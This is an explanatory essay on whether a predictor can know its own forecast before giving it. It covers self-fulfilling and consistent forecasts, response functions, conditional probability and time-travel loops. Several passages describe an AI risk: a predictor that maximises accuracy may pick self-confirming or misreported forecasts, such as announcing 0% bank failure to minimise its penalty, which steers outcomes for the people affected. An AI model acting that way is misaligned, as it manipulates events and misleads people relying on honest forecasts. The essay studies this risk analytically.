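# Can a Predictor Know Its Own Answer Before Giving It?

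## The puzzle and the words needed to state it

A predictor is any system, human or machine, that takes in data and returns a forecast. Weather services, stock analysts and language models are all predictors. Forecasts about people often change what they predict, because people read them and act on them. Textbook statistics assumes that forecasts have no such effect, which is true enough for the weather. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this effect ruined economic forecasting, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument and uses the word performativity for the causal influence of a prediction on its own target. This influence can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. A video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays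 it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that forecasts an empty road sends drivers onto it, which makes the forecast less accurate.

This can happen even with a simple predictor. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* describes a 2026 experiment in which 201 participants made repeated choices while an AI system predicted them under a fixed policy. Although the participants repeatedly saw its predictions fail, their behaviour came to depend on which policy they faced, and the system became more accurate because they had adapted to it.

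A predictor's output, meaning the forecast it actually gives, is an event that happens at a particular time. A predictor that models the world well may have reason to model that event too. If it already knows how it will answer a question, it must be certain that it will give that answer. Suppose it also represents the answer and the event it expects as a single item. Then certainty about the answer would be certainty about the event, and the predictor could treat any forecast as sure to come true simply because it was about to make it. That is absurd for a forecast of rain, but it is less obvious where the reasoning goes wrong.

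### The exchange of October 2019

The puzzle comes from "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story that Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, published on 15 October 2019. In the story, people argue over how a forecasting machine will behave. One of them, an engineer, remarks that "the answer to a question isn't really separate from the expected observation." The engineer argues that asking for the probability of an observation given the prediction of it amounts to asking for the probability of an event given that same event, which "just has to be one".

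John Maxwell replied two days later in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). In the section "Answering a Question by Having the Answer", he quoted the engineer and restated the point as the claim that a machine that already knows its prediction will be A must be certain that it will predict A. He objected that the machine does not know this at the relevant time, because it is still formulating the prediction, and that knowing it would require time travel.

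Maxwell did not expect such a machine to make self-fulfilling prophecies "by default", meaning without extra machinery. He illustrated the extra machinery with a stock analyst who thinks that a company's shares are overpriced and will still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst notices that it would make investors sell, after which the shares would probably no longer be overpriced. So the analyst drops the column and looks for one that will still be true once investors have read it. Maxwell claimed that a plain predictor does nothing like this. It turns input data (everything it can draw on while it works out one forecast) into an output, and no step checks the output against its own effects.

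Maxwell was not sure of it, and offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply how things might still go wrong. Demski replied that the engineer's probability of one holds "basically by definition", and that he had meant "given" in the sense of conditional probability. He was less willing to agree that the machine must be ignorant of its own output, since it might become fairly good at guessing it. A month later, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell listed several ways a machine with no self-awareness could still reach self-fulfilling forecasts. He paid the prize to a commenter called Bunthut. In January 2020, Rohin Shah wrote in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a summary of two years of research, that a system which maximises predictive accuracy ends up choosing self-confirming predictions, that these can be arbitrarily bad, and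 that keeping the system unaware of itself does not prevent this.

People cared about this puzzle because a machine that only answers questions looks like a safe way to use a very capable AI. It has no goals and takes no actions. But if several different answers would each turn out right once given, whatever determines which one the machine gives also partly determines what happens to the people who asked. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes the same worry about its own proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI": even a purely predictive system might in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

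*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of that proposal, describes a predictor that is never rewarded in training for the consequences of its answers but is still meant to forecast those consequences. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm becomes if the answer goes out than if the system abstains. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. The predictor therefore has to reason routinely about its own outputs.

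Two claims from the 2019 exchange need judging:

1. A predictor that knows what it will output must give that output probability one.
2. A predictor that is still working out its output cannot yet have that knowledge.

Both sound close to trivial, and neither proves much on its own. Certainty about an output is certainty about rain or a bank failure only if one also accepts the engineer's treatment of the answer and the event as the same thing. A predictor's ignorance of its coming output rules out self-fulfilling predictions only if such predictions require advance knowledge, which is far from clear. Demski's comment on Maxwell's post already warned that a system that never searches for self-fulfilling answers still has to do something when its answers affect events, and may converge on them anyway.

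### Credence and conditional probability

In the exchange, "probability" sometimes means how likely an event really is and sometimes how confident the predictor is. The usual term for this confidence is credence. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who is 80% confident that some possibility holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. One rough way to interpret that number is as a willingness to bet. The person would pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the possibility holds. This is more an aid to intuition than a definition, because someone who hates gambling can be confident and still refuse to bet.

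A conditional probability is the probability of one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the standard formula, which in the notation common today reads

P(S | T) = P(S and T) / P(T).

We get the engineer's result by putting the same proposition in both places. Let R be "it rains tomorrow", with a credence of 0.3. "R and R" is just R, so P(R | R) = 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. The same holds for any proposition whose credence is above zero. The credence in rain is still 0.3 afterwards, because we only supposed R for the calculation and did not learn that it was true.

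Finding it out does change the credence. Under the Bayesian principle of conditionalization, a predictor that learns some evidence sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest in proportion until they sum to one. Suppose a predictor thinks it will announce a 20%, 25% or 30% chance of a bank failure, with credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in those three outputs. If it somehow learns that the output will be 25%, the first and last credences fall to zero and the middle one rises from 0.5 to 1. This is a simple example of claim 1. The predictor is now certain that it will announce 25%, but its credence that the bank will fail is a separate number, which this calculation does not raise to one.

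### What happens to the event once the forecast is out

To describe the influence of a forecast on an event, one needs a rule that links them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it the response function. Here f(p) stands for the true probability of the event once the predictor has announced the forecast p. (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the same notation for what the forecaster believes after making the forecast. The two readings agree when the forecaster understands its own influence correctly.)

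A forecast is consistent if it is still right after the announcement:

f(p) = p.

Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader learns very little from a prediction p if f(p) can be far from p. After an announcement of "10%", for example, the real chance might be 60%.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, working on prices, and Herbert Simon, working on election forecasts, showed, contrary to Morgenstern, that a consistent forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. When the forecast is a single probability p, the true probability f(p) cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. So the difference f(p) − p starts at zero or higher and ends at zero or lower, and because it is continuous, it must equal zero at some p, which is then a consistent forecast.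 If f has a jump, a consistent forecast may not exist. For example, if drivers crowd onto a road whenever the announced chance of a jam is under 50%, making the real chance 90%, and otherwise avoid it, making the real chance 10%, then every possible announcement is wrong.

There can also be more than one consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints p, the probability of a run becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right. The bank would probably survive if the newspaper printed 10% and probably fail if it printed 90%, but accuracy alone gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) identifies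 this difficulty as the old problem that self-fulfilling prophecies are not unique.

"Self-fulfilling" and "consistent" mean different things, though writers on the subject often use them interchangeably. Maxwell, for example, remarked in the comments that he had taken fixed points and self-fulfilling prophecies to be basically the same thing. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true at least partly because somebody made it, so it must have a causal influence. A forecast can be consistent without any influence, because consistency requires only that the numbers match.

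### Three questions to carry forward

A rain forecast does not affect whether it rains. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.3 whatever the predictor announces, so that f(p) = 0.3 for every announced probability p. The only consistent forecast is then 0.3, and it is not self-fulfilling. The predictor could know days ahead, with credence one, that it would announce 30%, and the probability of rain would still be 0.3.

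**"Will the bank fail?"** Here the forecast matters, within limits. Let

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.

If the announced probability of failure is 0, the bank still has a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Announcing 1 frightens depositors and raises that chance to 70%. A consistent forecast must satisfy p = 0.1 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.25. No other forecast is consistent, because any change in the announcement changes the true probability by only 0.6 times as much.

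The same rule fits a model that *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls drift, in which the true probability is a weighted average of the forecast and a baseline. The baseline is the probability that would hold if the forecast had no effect. With a weight of 0.6 on the forecast and a baseline of 0.25, the average is 0.6p + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6p + 0.1, which is the bank rule. A weight of zero gives the rain case. On this reading, the consistent forecast equals the baseline, so this bank is a milder case than the newspaper's.

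Even so, it shows that consistency and self-fulfilment are different properties. Suppose the predictor announces 90%. The true chance of failure rises from the baseline of 25% to 64%, so the forecast is wrong by 26 points. If the bank then fails because depositors panicked, the warning will have helped cause the failure, even though the forecast was inconsistent. A forecast of 25% is consistent, but the bank still survives three times out of four.

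An operator types **"What will you print?"** and the machine prints one answer. The event in question is the printing of that answer, whereas rain depends on the atmosphere and the bank depends on its books and depositors. If the machine prints "blue", no outside fact could have made the answer wrong. For this question, unlike the other two, the engineer's remark is literally true: the answer and the expected observation are the same thing.

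## Separating the forecast from the event it is about

We can find the weak step in the engineer's reasoning using two letters. Let R stand for "the predictor outputs this forecast" and E for "the event happens". In the bank example, R is the predictor announcing a 25% chance of failure, and E is the bank failing. In this notation, the engineer argues as follows.

1. The probability of the observation, given the prediction of it, is P(E | R).
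2. The answer is not really separate from the expected observation, so E and R are the same proposition.
3. Putting R in place of E turns P(E | R) into P(R | R).
4. P(R | R) = 1.
5. So P(E | R) = 1.

If the predictor also knows R, one more step gives P(E) = 1.

Nobody disputes line 4, which Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls "about as basic a fact about conditional probability as there can be". Lines 3 and 5 are routine steps. The argument therefore depends on line 2, which is false for the bank because it can still either fail or survive after the predictor announces 25%.

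Maxwell's restatement, which Demski accepted as true "basically by definition", amounts to P(R) = 1 for a predictor that knows R. P(R | R) = 1 is even safer to assert, because it holds for a predictor that has no idea what it will announce. Neither formula contains E, so neither can support a conclusion about the bank.

To get from R to E, one has to go through the law of total probability:

P(E) = P(E | R) P(R) + P(E and not R).

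When P(R) = 1, the last term is zero, so P(E) = P(E | R). If the predictor is certain of its output, the probability of the event is just its probability after that output is announced. That probability depends on the depositors and the bank's books, and it equals 1 only if a failure is certain to follow the announcement.

### Certainty about a forecast and certainty in it

Take again the predictor that expects to announce a 20%, 25% or 30% chance of failure, with credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The bank's response function, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, gives true failure probabilities of 0.22, 0.25 and 0.28 for those announcements. If the choice of announcement carries no other news about the bank, the predictor's overall credence in a failure is

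0.3 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.247.

Once the predictor learns that it will announce 25%, its credence in E moves only from 0.247 to 0.25. It is then certain of its forecast but still far from certain that a failure will occur.

People treat other forecasters this way all the time. In Hájek's example, someone who trusts the local weather forecaster has a credence of 0.1 in rain, given that the forecaster's probability for rain is 0.1. A listener who hears the forecast clearly is sure what the forecaster thinks but still has a credence of 0.1 in rain. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle extends the rule to one's own later opinions. It says that a reasoner's current credence in a claim, given that its later credence in that claim will be x, should be x. A predictor that foresees its own honest forecast has a reason to adopt the probability in that forecast, which is 1 only if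 the forecast is "certain".

The announced number need not match the predictor's credence in the event, either. Forecasters are often scored with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports as long as the forecast doesn't influence the event. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when it does, the report with the best expected score is generally not a consistent one. In the bank example, suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. The expected penalty for announcing p is then 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², which is smallest at p = 0. A predictor built to minimise that penalty would announce a 0% chance of failure and expect a penalty of 0.1, compared with 0.1875 for the consistent forecast of 25%. So it could know for certain that it will announce 0%, while its credence in a failure is 10%.

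| Output the predictor is certain to give | P(R) | P(E given R) |
|---|---|---|
| "30% chance of rain" | 1 | 0.3 |
| "25% chance that the bank fails" | 1 | 0.25 |
| "0% chance that the bank fails" | 1 | 0.1 |
| "90% chance that the bank fails" | 1 | 0.64 |
| "blue", in reply to "What will you print?" | 1 | 1 |

E and R are the same event only in the last row, so line 2 is true there and the engineer's conclusion follows. That conclusion is still conditional, so a machine undecided between "blue" and "red" has P(E | R) = 1 but may have a credence of only 0.5 in either word. This is separate from how many answers to such a question would be correct. A small change to the question can also make E and R different events. For example, "What will the log file show that you printed?" is about the log entry, which closely follows the printing but can fail to happen if the disk is full.

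Line 2 is tempting partly because a predictor usually decides what to say by deciding what will happen, so the two questions seem like one to the predictor. Many researchers make the same mistake when they study language models. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and they take those numbers as the probabilities of the events the words describe. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) objects that this assumes "equivalence between what is said and what is true". Its example is a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. To guess the next toss correctly as often as possible, a model should always answer "heads", which makes it right 70% of the time. If it answered "heads" only 70% of the time, it would be right just 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). So for the best guesser, P(R) is 1 and P(E) is 0.7.

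A model's word probabilities would equal the event probabilities if it were trained purely to imitate faithful reports in which each event appeared as often as it really happens. Ordinary text doesn't meet this condition. Language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability as part of its answer. The output R is then the statement "70%" and the event E is the coin landing heads, so readers are unlikely to confuse the two.

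### What certainty about the output costs

Certainty about R causes a difficulty of its own. If the predictor is certain to announce 25%, every other announcement has probability zero. Someone may still want to know how likely a failure would be if it announced 60%. The ratio formula gives

P(E | announce 60%) = P(E and announce 60%) / P(announce 60%) = 0 / 0,

which is undefined. Yet the question has a perfectly good answer, since f(0.6) = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.46. Even the engineer's triviality breaks down here. The probability that the predictor announces 60%, given that it announces 60%, also comes out as 0/0. Hájek makes the point with a die. Someone who learns that it landed odd gives "even" probability zero, after which the formula has no value for the probability of "even" given "even", which ought to be one.

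A predictor needs such numbers to compare the answer it is about to give with an alternative. For instance, the guardrail in the Bengio group's 2026 proposal needs one probability for releasing an answer and another for abstaining.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same breakdown in an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent already knows which one it will take, it cannot use conditioning to work out what the other would bring. An agent that reasons by logical proof may instead choose badly, because in classical logic "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true whenever the agent does not take the $10. The paper describes an agent that can prove this sentence, takes the $5 because of the proof, and thereby makes the sentence true. Similarly, a predictor that will not announce 60% could prove that announcing 60% would certainly ruin the bank, or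 certainly save it.

**Treating conditional probability as basic.** Hájek's own remedy is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi had already written axioms that start from conditional probability and derive ordinary probability from it. The ratio survives in Popper's system as a constraint:

P(A and B) = P(A, given B) × P(B).

"60%, given 60%" can then have probability one even when P(60%) is zero, but the constraint no longer determines much. For a failure given an announcement of 60%, the constraint becomes 0 = P(E, given 60%) × 0, which 0.46 and 0.9 both satisfy. The predictor may hold the right number, but it has to get it from something other than the constraint.

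Taking limits does not reliably supply a probability conditional on an event of probability zero. For example, suppose a random point on a globe lies on the equator, a line with zero area. If we calculate the probability that it is in the western hemisphere using thinner and thinner bands around the equator, we get one half when the bands have even width, but more than half when they are wider in the west. Rescorla's *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox* discusses a famous puzzle of this kind, which suggests that such probabilities are indeterminate or ill-posed. A predictor with three possible announcements also has no sequence of ever thinner bands from which to take a limit.

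One remedy is to use the causal response function, which avoids conditioning on the output. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* explains the difference between conditioning and intervening with sun tans and vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels tend to be tanned, because sunlight causes both, but giving people vitamin D artificially would probably not tan them. Conditioning means looking at the people who already have high levels, whereas intervening means raising the levels and seeing what happens. The response function describes an intervention. If someone sets the announcement to 60%, the bank fails with probability 0.46. This result doesn't depend on how likely the predictor was to announce 60%, so the function still applies when that likelihood is zero.

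This approach requires someone to find out the function f, which gives the chance of the event when the forecast p is announced. Suppose a newspaper has announced a 25% chance of failure for every bank with the same books, and a quarter of those banks failed. The rule f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p fits that record, and so does a rule on which the chance is 25% whatever the newspaper prints. If the newspaper announced 60% instead, the chance of failure would be 46% under the first rule and 25% under the second. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a predictor always gives the same output for the same inputs, and its outputs affect what happens, then data from its use cannot reveal that effect without further assumptions.

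Adding random noise to a predictor's outputs makes it possible to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the data behind it. But a lender would then have to assign interest rates to applicants at random, which regulators do not currently allow, and a newspaper would sometimes have to report falsely that a sound bank was in trouble. The alternative is to assume something about the form of the effect. Suppose an outcome equals αx + βŷ, where x is what the predictor sees and ŷ is its prediction. If the prediction is just a multiple of x, no amount of data can separate α from β. If the prediction also contains a term in x², and x itself has only a linear effect on the outcome, any curvature in the outcome must come from the prediction, so β can be recovered. In simulations built on census income data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gave a learning system past predictions as an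 extra input. When the effect of those predictions could not be determined from the data, the extra input made the system worse at predicting outcomes under a new predictor.

The ratio formula works again if the predictor leaves some credence, say 0.01, for announcing 60%: 0.0046 / 0.01 = 0.46. Hájek objects that ordinary conditionalization raises the evidence to probability one, so anyone who forbids such certainty must call every such update irrational. Easwaran traces a reply to Richard Jeffrey, who held that no evidence arrives with complete certainty. On his view, an observation only shifts credence among a set of alternatives and leaves the probabilities conditional on each alternative unchanged. A predictor that updates this way can become 99.9% sure of announcing 25% without reaching the certainty that started the puzzle, and it keeps its conditional probability of 0.46 given an announcement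 of 60%.

A more serious problem is that the conditional probability may be defined and still be wrong for the purpose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it goes right only when it is insane. The same problem arises with the bank. Its chance of failure is 0.6p + 0.4b, where p is the announced forecast and b is the baseline, currently 0.25. If the predictor always makes consistent forecasts, it would announce 60% only after discovering that the baseline was 60%, so P(E | announce 60%) is 0.6. But if it announced 60% about the bank as it stands, the chance of failure would be 0.46. Both figures are correct, but only 0.46 describes what the announcement would do.

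An agent could instead try each option occasionally and learn from the results, a method called epsilon-exploration. Demski and Garrabrant note that this works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. Even then, an act done unpredictably can have different effects from the same act done routinely. A trainee security guard might get away with one random theft, but an employer who can read character would never hire someone who steals as a policy. Readers might likewise dismiss one strange warning from a newspaper but react differently if it printed such warnings regularly.

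### A test for the confusion

We can check an argument that ends with a claim about the event, E, by replacing the event with rain, which no forecast affects, and leaving the rest unchanged. If every step is as good as before, the argument would also prove that rain is certain, so somewhere it has substituted the forecast, R, for E.

The engineer's argument about the bank fails this test, because "the machine knows it will print its forecast, so the forecast event is certain" applies equally well to rain. The argument that a 90% warning will frighten depositors and bring the bank down does not carry over, since a forecast has no effect on whether it rains. That argument may be wrong about the depositors, but it keeps the forecast and the event separate. When the question is "What will you print?", substituting rain breaks the step that treats the answer and the event as the same thing, and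 that step was true for the original question.

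## Establishing what exists before the answer does

Maxwell's objection is about the order of events. Suppose an operator asks a predictor at 9:00 how likely the bank is to fail, and the predictor answers at 9:10.

| Time | What happens | What exists by then |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The operator freezes the input data | Data and program |
| 9:00 to 9:10 | The computation runs | Data, program and intermediate results |
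| 9:10 | The machine prints "25%" | The output |
| 9:11 | The operator reads the printout | Knowledge gained by reading the output |

The machine cannot know its output by reading it until 9:10, and by then the computation is over. For the reading to influence the computation at 9:05, information would have to travel back five minutes. This is Maxwell's time-travel argument, and it is sound for knowledge gained by reading the output.

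Maxwell also made the point in terms of a "predictive model" whose output should be kept out of its own "input data". On a first run, the data can't contain the forecast because it doesn't exist yet. By a second run, the first forecast is a fact that anyone can add to the dataset, so Maxwell advised against running the model again with that forecast included. He also assumed that the data stay completely static while the model works. Together, these requirements form the static-data condition, under which the input data must not change during a forecast or contain that forecast.

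Freezing the data prevents a problem that the time-travel argument doesn't rule out. By 9:07 the machine may have a running estimate of 24.8%. If a log of that estimate enters the input data, the rest of the computation can use it as a very good indication of the output, without anything going back in time. Something similar happens when a language model rereads its own words as it writes. Maxwell offered "no guarantees" for a model that uses observations of its own prediction process while it is still predicting. He wondered whether human brains have a safeguard against this, since otherwise noticing that one has become surer of something might make one surer still. He suspected that groups of people do fall into such cascades, and that this explains intellectual fashions, but he gave no evidence for either idea.

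His stock analyst has also formed an opinion before the column expressing it is published, so they can think about the planned column's effects. The published column does not exist yet, and it may differ from the plan.

### Determined, inferable and known

Suppose someone types 4,817 × 392 into a calculator. The two numbers determine the answer, 1,888,264, before anyone has worked it out. Whether a person can infer it before the calculator displays it depends on their method and speed, and they don't know it until they have done so. They can know some things about it sooner. It must end in 4, because 7 × 2 = 14, and it must be below two million, because 5,000 × 400 is two million.

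The same goes for the predictor. If its program has no random steps, the program and the frozen data determine at 9:00 that it will print 25%. An operator with a copy of both and a computer five times as fast can infer this by 9:02. The operator then knows the output eight minutes before it exists, without having read it. The machine might also infer something about its output from its past forecasts, a simulation of itself or a rough self-model. Maxwell's argument rules out only knowledge gained by reading the output.

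He might reply that a machine that has inferred its own answer has in effect already made its prediction. That is true if "prediction" means the conclusion the machine reaches internally. But then the argument shows only that nobody reaches a conclusion before reaching it, and it no longer limits what the machine can know about its output. A machine that settles on 25% at 9:04 and then spends six minutes formatting the report knows during those six minutes what it will print.

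Demski thought that a predictor might become fairly good at guessing its own output, but that its forecasts might change too fast for it to learn if it started to anticipate them and shift them in response. It would then have to make do with knowing its output in less detail.

Another difficulty arises if the operator gives the inferred forecast to the machine. Suppose the operator learns from the fast copy that the machine will print 25%, and types this into the machine's data at 9:03, seven minutes before the machine is due to print. The copy ran without that extra line of data, so the machine may now print something else. To allow for this, the operator would have had to give the copy its own result before it had produced one.

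*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Jenann Ismael, 2019) examines an extreme case, a box that flashes red if told it will flash green, and green if told it will flash red. A bystander who overhears the prediction can easily say what the box will do. But the person who has to make the prediction cannot get it right, however much they know about the past, because their prediction is one of the causes of the flash. Similarly, the operator's inference about the machine is reliable only while it stays out of the machine's data, as the static-data condition requires.

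"Determined" also needs a qualification, because the data and the program determine the output only if nothing else interferes. Ismael points out that, under Newton's laws, a list of past events fixes a later event only if the list contains everything there is, since anything left out could change the forces at work. Suppose the predictor runs on a satellite, and a flare erupts on the Sun at 8:59. Its X-rays take a little over eight minutes to arrive, so they could corrupt the satellite's memory at 9:07, in the middle of the computation. Under relativity, no signal from the flare can reach the satellite by 9:00, so nobody there can be certain in advance that nothing will interfere. This is a good reason for a predictor to stop at a credence of, say, 0.999 in its own output.

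### If the answer did arrive early

Maxwell ended his post with open questions, including what would follow if time travel is possible but we haven't discovered it. There is a large literature on what would happen.

Ismael distinguishes information about the future from information from the future. Astronomers derive information about next year's eclipses from past observations and the laws of motion. Information from the future, which she compares to information from crystal balls, cannot be derived that way. The fast copy gives the operator information about the machine's output, whereas a 9:10 printout that arrived at 9:00 would be information from the future.

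Ismael's distinction also partly supports Maxwell's remark about time travel. Complete certainty about a future event would require the total state of the world, including influences that have not yet arrived, and she argues that this too is information from the future. So Maxwell's remark holds even for inference if "know" means absolute certainty about a physical output, but not if 99.9% certainty is enough.

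For the printout to arrive before the computation that produces it, a later event would have to cause an earlier one. Nobody would have to travel through time, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013) does not count someone who sees the future in a working crystal ball as a time traveller. The printout would also help cause the computation, creating a closed causal loop. General relativity has solutions containing closed timelike curves, paths along which an object would return to its own past. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) describes whether they can really exist as one of the great unsolved problems of theoretical physics.

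Loops like this seem to threaten contradiction. Ismael quotes a 1972 example from the philosopher John Earman. A rocket will fire a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the returning probe. If the rocket fires, the probe arrives before the launch and the sensor detects it, so the switch comes on and the rocket does not fire. If the rocket does not fire, there is no probe to detect, so the switch stays off and the rocket fires.

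A contradiction cannot happen, so in any world that contains this rocket, something goes wrong with it. Perhaps the sensor misses the probe, or the switch jams. Lewis (1976) makes the same point in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* with Tim, who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait to shoot his grandfather in 1921. Tim has a good rifle and a clear shot, but his grandfather died in bed in 1957. There is only one 1921, and Tim does not kill him in it. A loop therefore rules out whole histories, including some starting arrangements of rockets and switches that would be possible in a world without the loop.

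If time travellers kept trying to change the past, accidents such as jammed guns and slips on banana peels would have to keep stopping them. Paul Horwich argued in 1987 that such runs of coincidence make time travel improbable, and Huw Price agreed in 1996. Nicholas Smith and Ismael answered that this begs the question, because the coincidences are unlikely only if there is no time travel. In *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel* (2026), Price now accepts their objection but still finds time travel highly implausible by the ordinary standards for choosing between theories. He notes that a similar defence could save Aristotle's physics from Galileo by blaming an accident whenever an experiment with falling stones contradicted it. Maxwell's assumption that answers do not travel back in time is therefore about as safe as any assumption in physics, though it is not a logical truth.

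Some loops stay consistent without a breakdown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics* describes a camera that photographs an object coming out of a time machine, where the object is the developed film from that same photograph. A negative reverses light and dark, but if the film is a uniform mid-grey, its negative can be the same grey. If shades are numbered from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the shade of the negative depends continuously on the shade of the object, some shade must reproduce itself. John Wheeler and Richard Feynman first used continuity in this way in 1949. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon applied the same mathematics to public forecasts five years later.

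### Which answer would arrive

Suppose the predictor's 9:10 printout is sent back to it at 9:00. The predictor receives the forecast p, works out the true probability of the event once p is public, and at 9:10 prints that number, f(p), where f is the response function. The two printouts are the same piece of paper, so f(p) must equal p, which means the forecast must be consistent.

| Question | Response function | Printouts that can arrive |
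|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | f(p) = 0.3 | 30% |
| Will the bank fail? | f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p | 25% |
| Will there be a run on the newspaper's bank? | f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) | 10%, 60% or 90% |
| Will the road jam? | 0.9 if p is under 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | None |

The road example has the same structure as Earman's rocket. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (2008) describes the grandfather paradox the same way, as a rule with no fixed point. In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed resolving the paradox by letting the loop carry probabilities instead of one definite value. The 2008 paper explains that the time traveller is born with probability one half, and if born she goes back and kills her grandfather, so she is born with probability one half. On the road, the machine would receive "10%" half the time and "90%" half the time,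 and print the other number each time, so the proportions entering and leaving the loop would match. This makes the loop consistent, but every forecast is still wrong by 80 percentage points and so doesn't help drivers.

The newspaper's bank has the opposite problem. Suppose the machine receives "90%". It checks what would happen if the newspaper printed that, finds that the chance of a run would be exactly 90%, and prints it. If it had received "10%", the same check would have confirmed 10%. The frozen data are the same in both cases, and in both the machine has flawless evidence of what it will say and ends up with a correct forecast. But that evidence doesn't explain why it received one number rather than the other.

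A machine has even less to base its answer on when the question is "What will you print?" If it prints whatever it receives, "blue" will be correct if it receives "blue", and the same is true of any other word. A machine that answered the bank question by copying its printout would also be right about its own output every time, but it could be wrong about the bank. For example, it could receive "90%" and print "90%" when the true chance of failure was 64%.

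Philosophers have long discussed information that appears from nowhere in this way. In Lewis's example, a time traveller tells his younger self how to build a time machine. The younger man grows older, builds the machine and goes back to pass on the instructions. Each step has an ordinary explanation, since the younger man learns the instructions from the older man, who remembers being told them. But Lewis thinks "there is simply no answer" to where the information originally came from. He finds this strange but no worse than the Big Bang or the decay of a tritium atom, which most people accept as having no cause.

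*The Temporal Epistemic Anomaly* objects that a causal loop is never cut off from its surroundings. Light, heat and gravity from outside act on everything in it, so outside events are partial causes of the loop, and only the origin of the information remains unexplained. The article allows that people could acquire knowledge nobody ever discovered, but makes an exception for the plans of the time machine, arguing that they would have to be logically prior to themselves. This exception looks weak, because everything that goes round a causal loop is among its own causes. With or without it, a forecast would be allowed.

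*Treating Time Travel Quantum Mechanically* (Allen 2014) argues that information without a source appears exactly when a theory permits more than one outcome and gives no probabilities for them. For example, a mathematician reads a proof in a book, then travels back and writes it in the book for their younger self to find. In the simplest model the proof is a single bit, and both 0 and 1 are consistent. With N bits, every possible string is consistent, so the "proof" could settle a famous problem or be nonsense. Deutsch's model doesn't remove the ambiguity, because any mixture of 0 and 1 is also consistent. Deutsch suggested an extra rule that nature picks the consistent state with the most entropy, which here means even odds. This rule selects an answer, but it has to be added from outside the loop.

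An independent check can rule out wrong answers. In *Wormhole Time Machines and Multiple Histories* (2021), a wormhole opens only if someone enters the right password, and Alice knows that it is "42" only because she saw her older self type it. Nobody ever worked out the password, but a wrong one could not have appeared, because the entrance would have stayed closed and her older self would have had no exit to come out of.

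Computer scientists have turned this into a method of calculation. Suppose we build a loop to find a factor of 8,633. It receives a number from 2 to 8,632. If the number divides 8,633, the loop sends it back unchanged. Otherwise it sends back the next number, returning to 2 after 8,632. Only 89 and 97 come back unchanged, so one of them must appear. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes solutions found this way as arriving "as if by magic". *Computers with closed timelike curves can solve hard problems* attributes such answers to "brute-force search loops which are never actually executed", and treats their oddity as another reason to doubt that closed timelike curves exist.

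The rain forecast and the first bank forecast have a check of this kind. Only one number is consistent with the loop in each case, and it is determined by atmospheric data for the rain and by the bank's books and its depositors' behaviour for the bank. An early printout would then be useful, at least if checking a forecast takes less work than producing one. The forecast for the newspaper's bank also has a check, but three numbers pass it. The question "What will you print?" has no check, so the machine could learn from a message from the future what it is going to print, but the message would give it no reason to print that.

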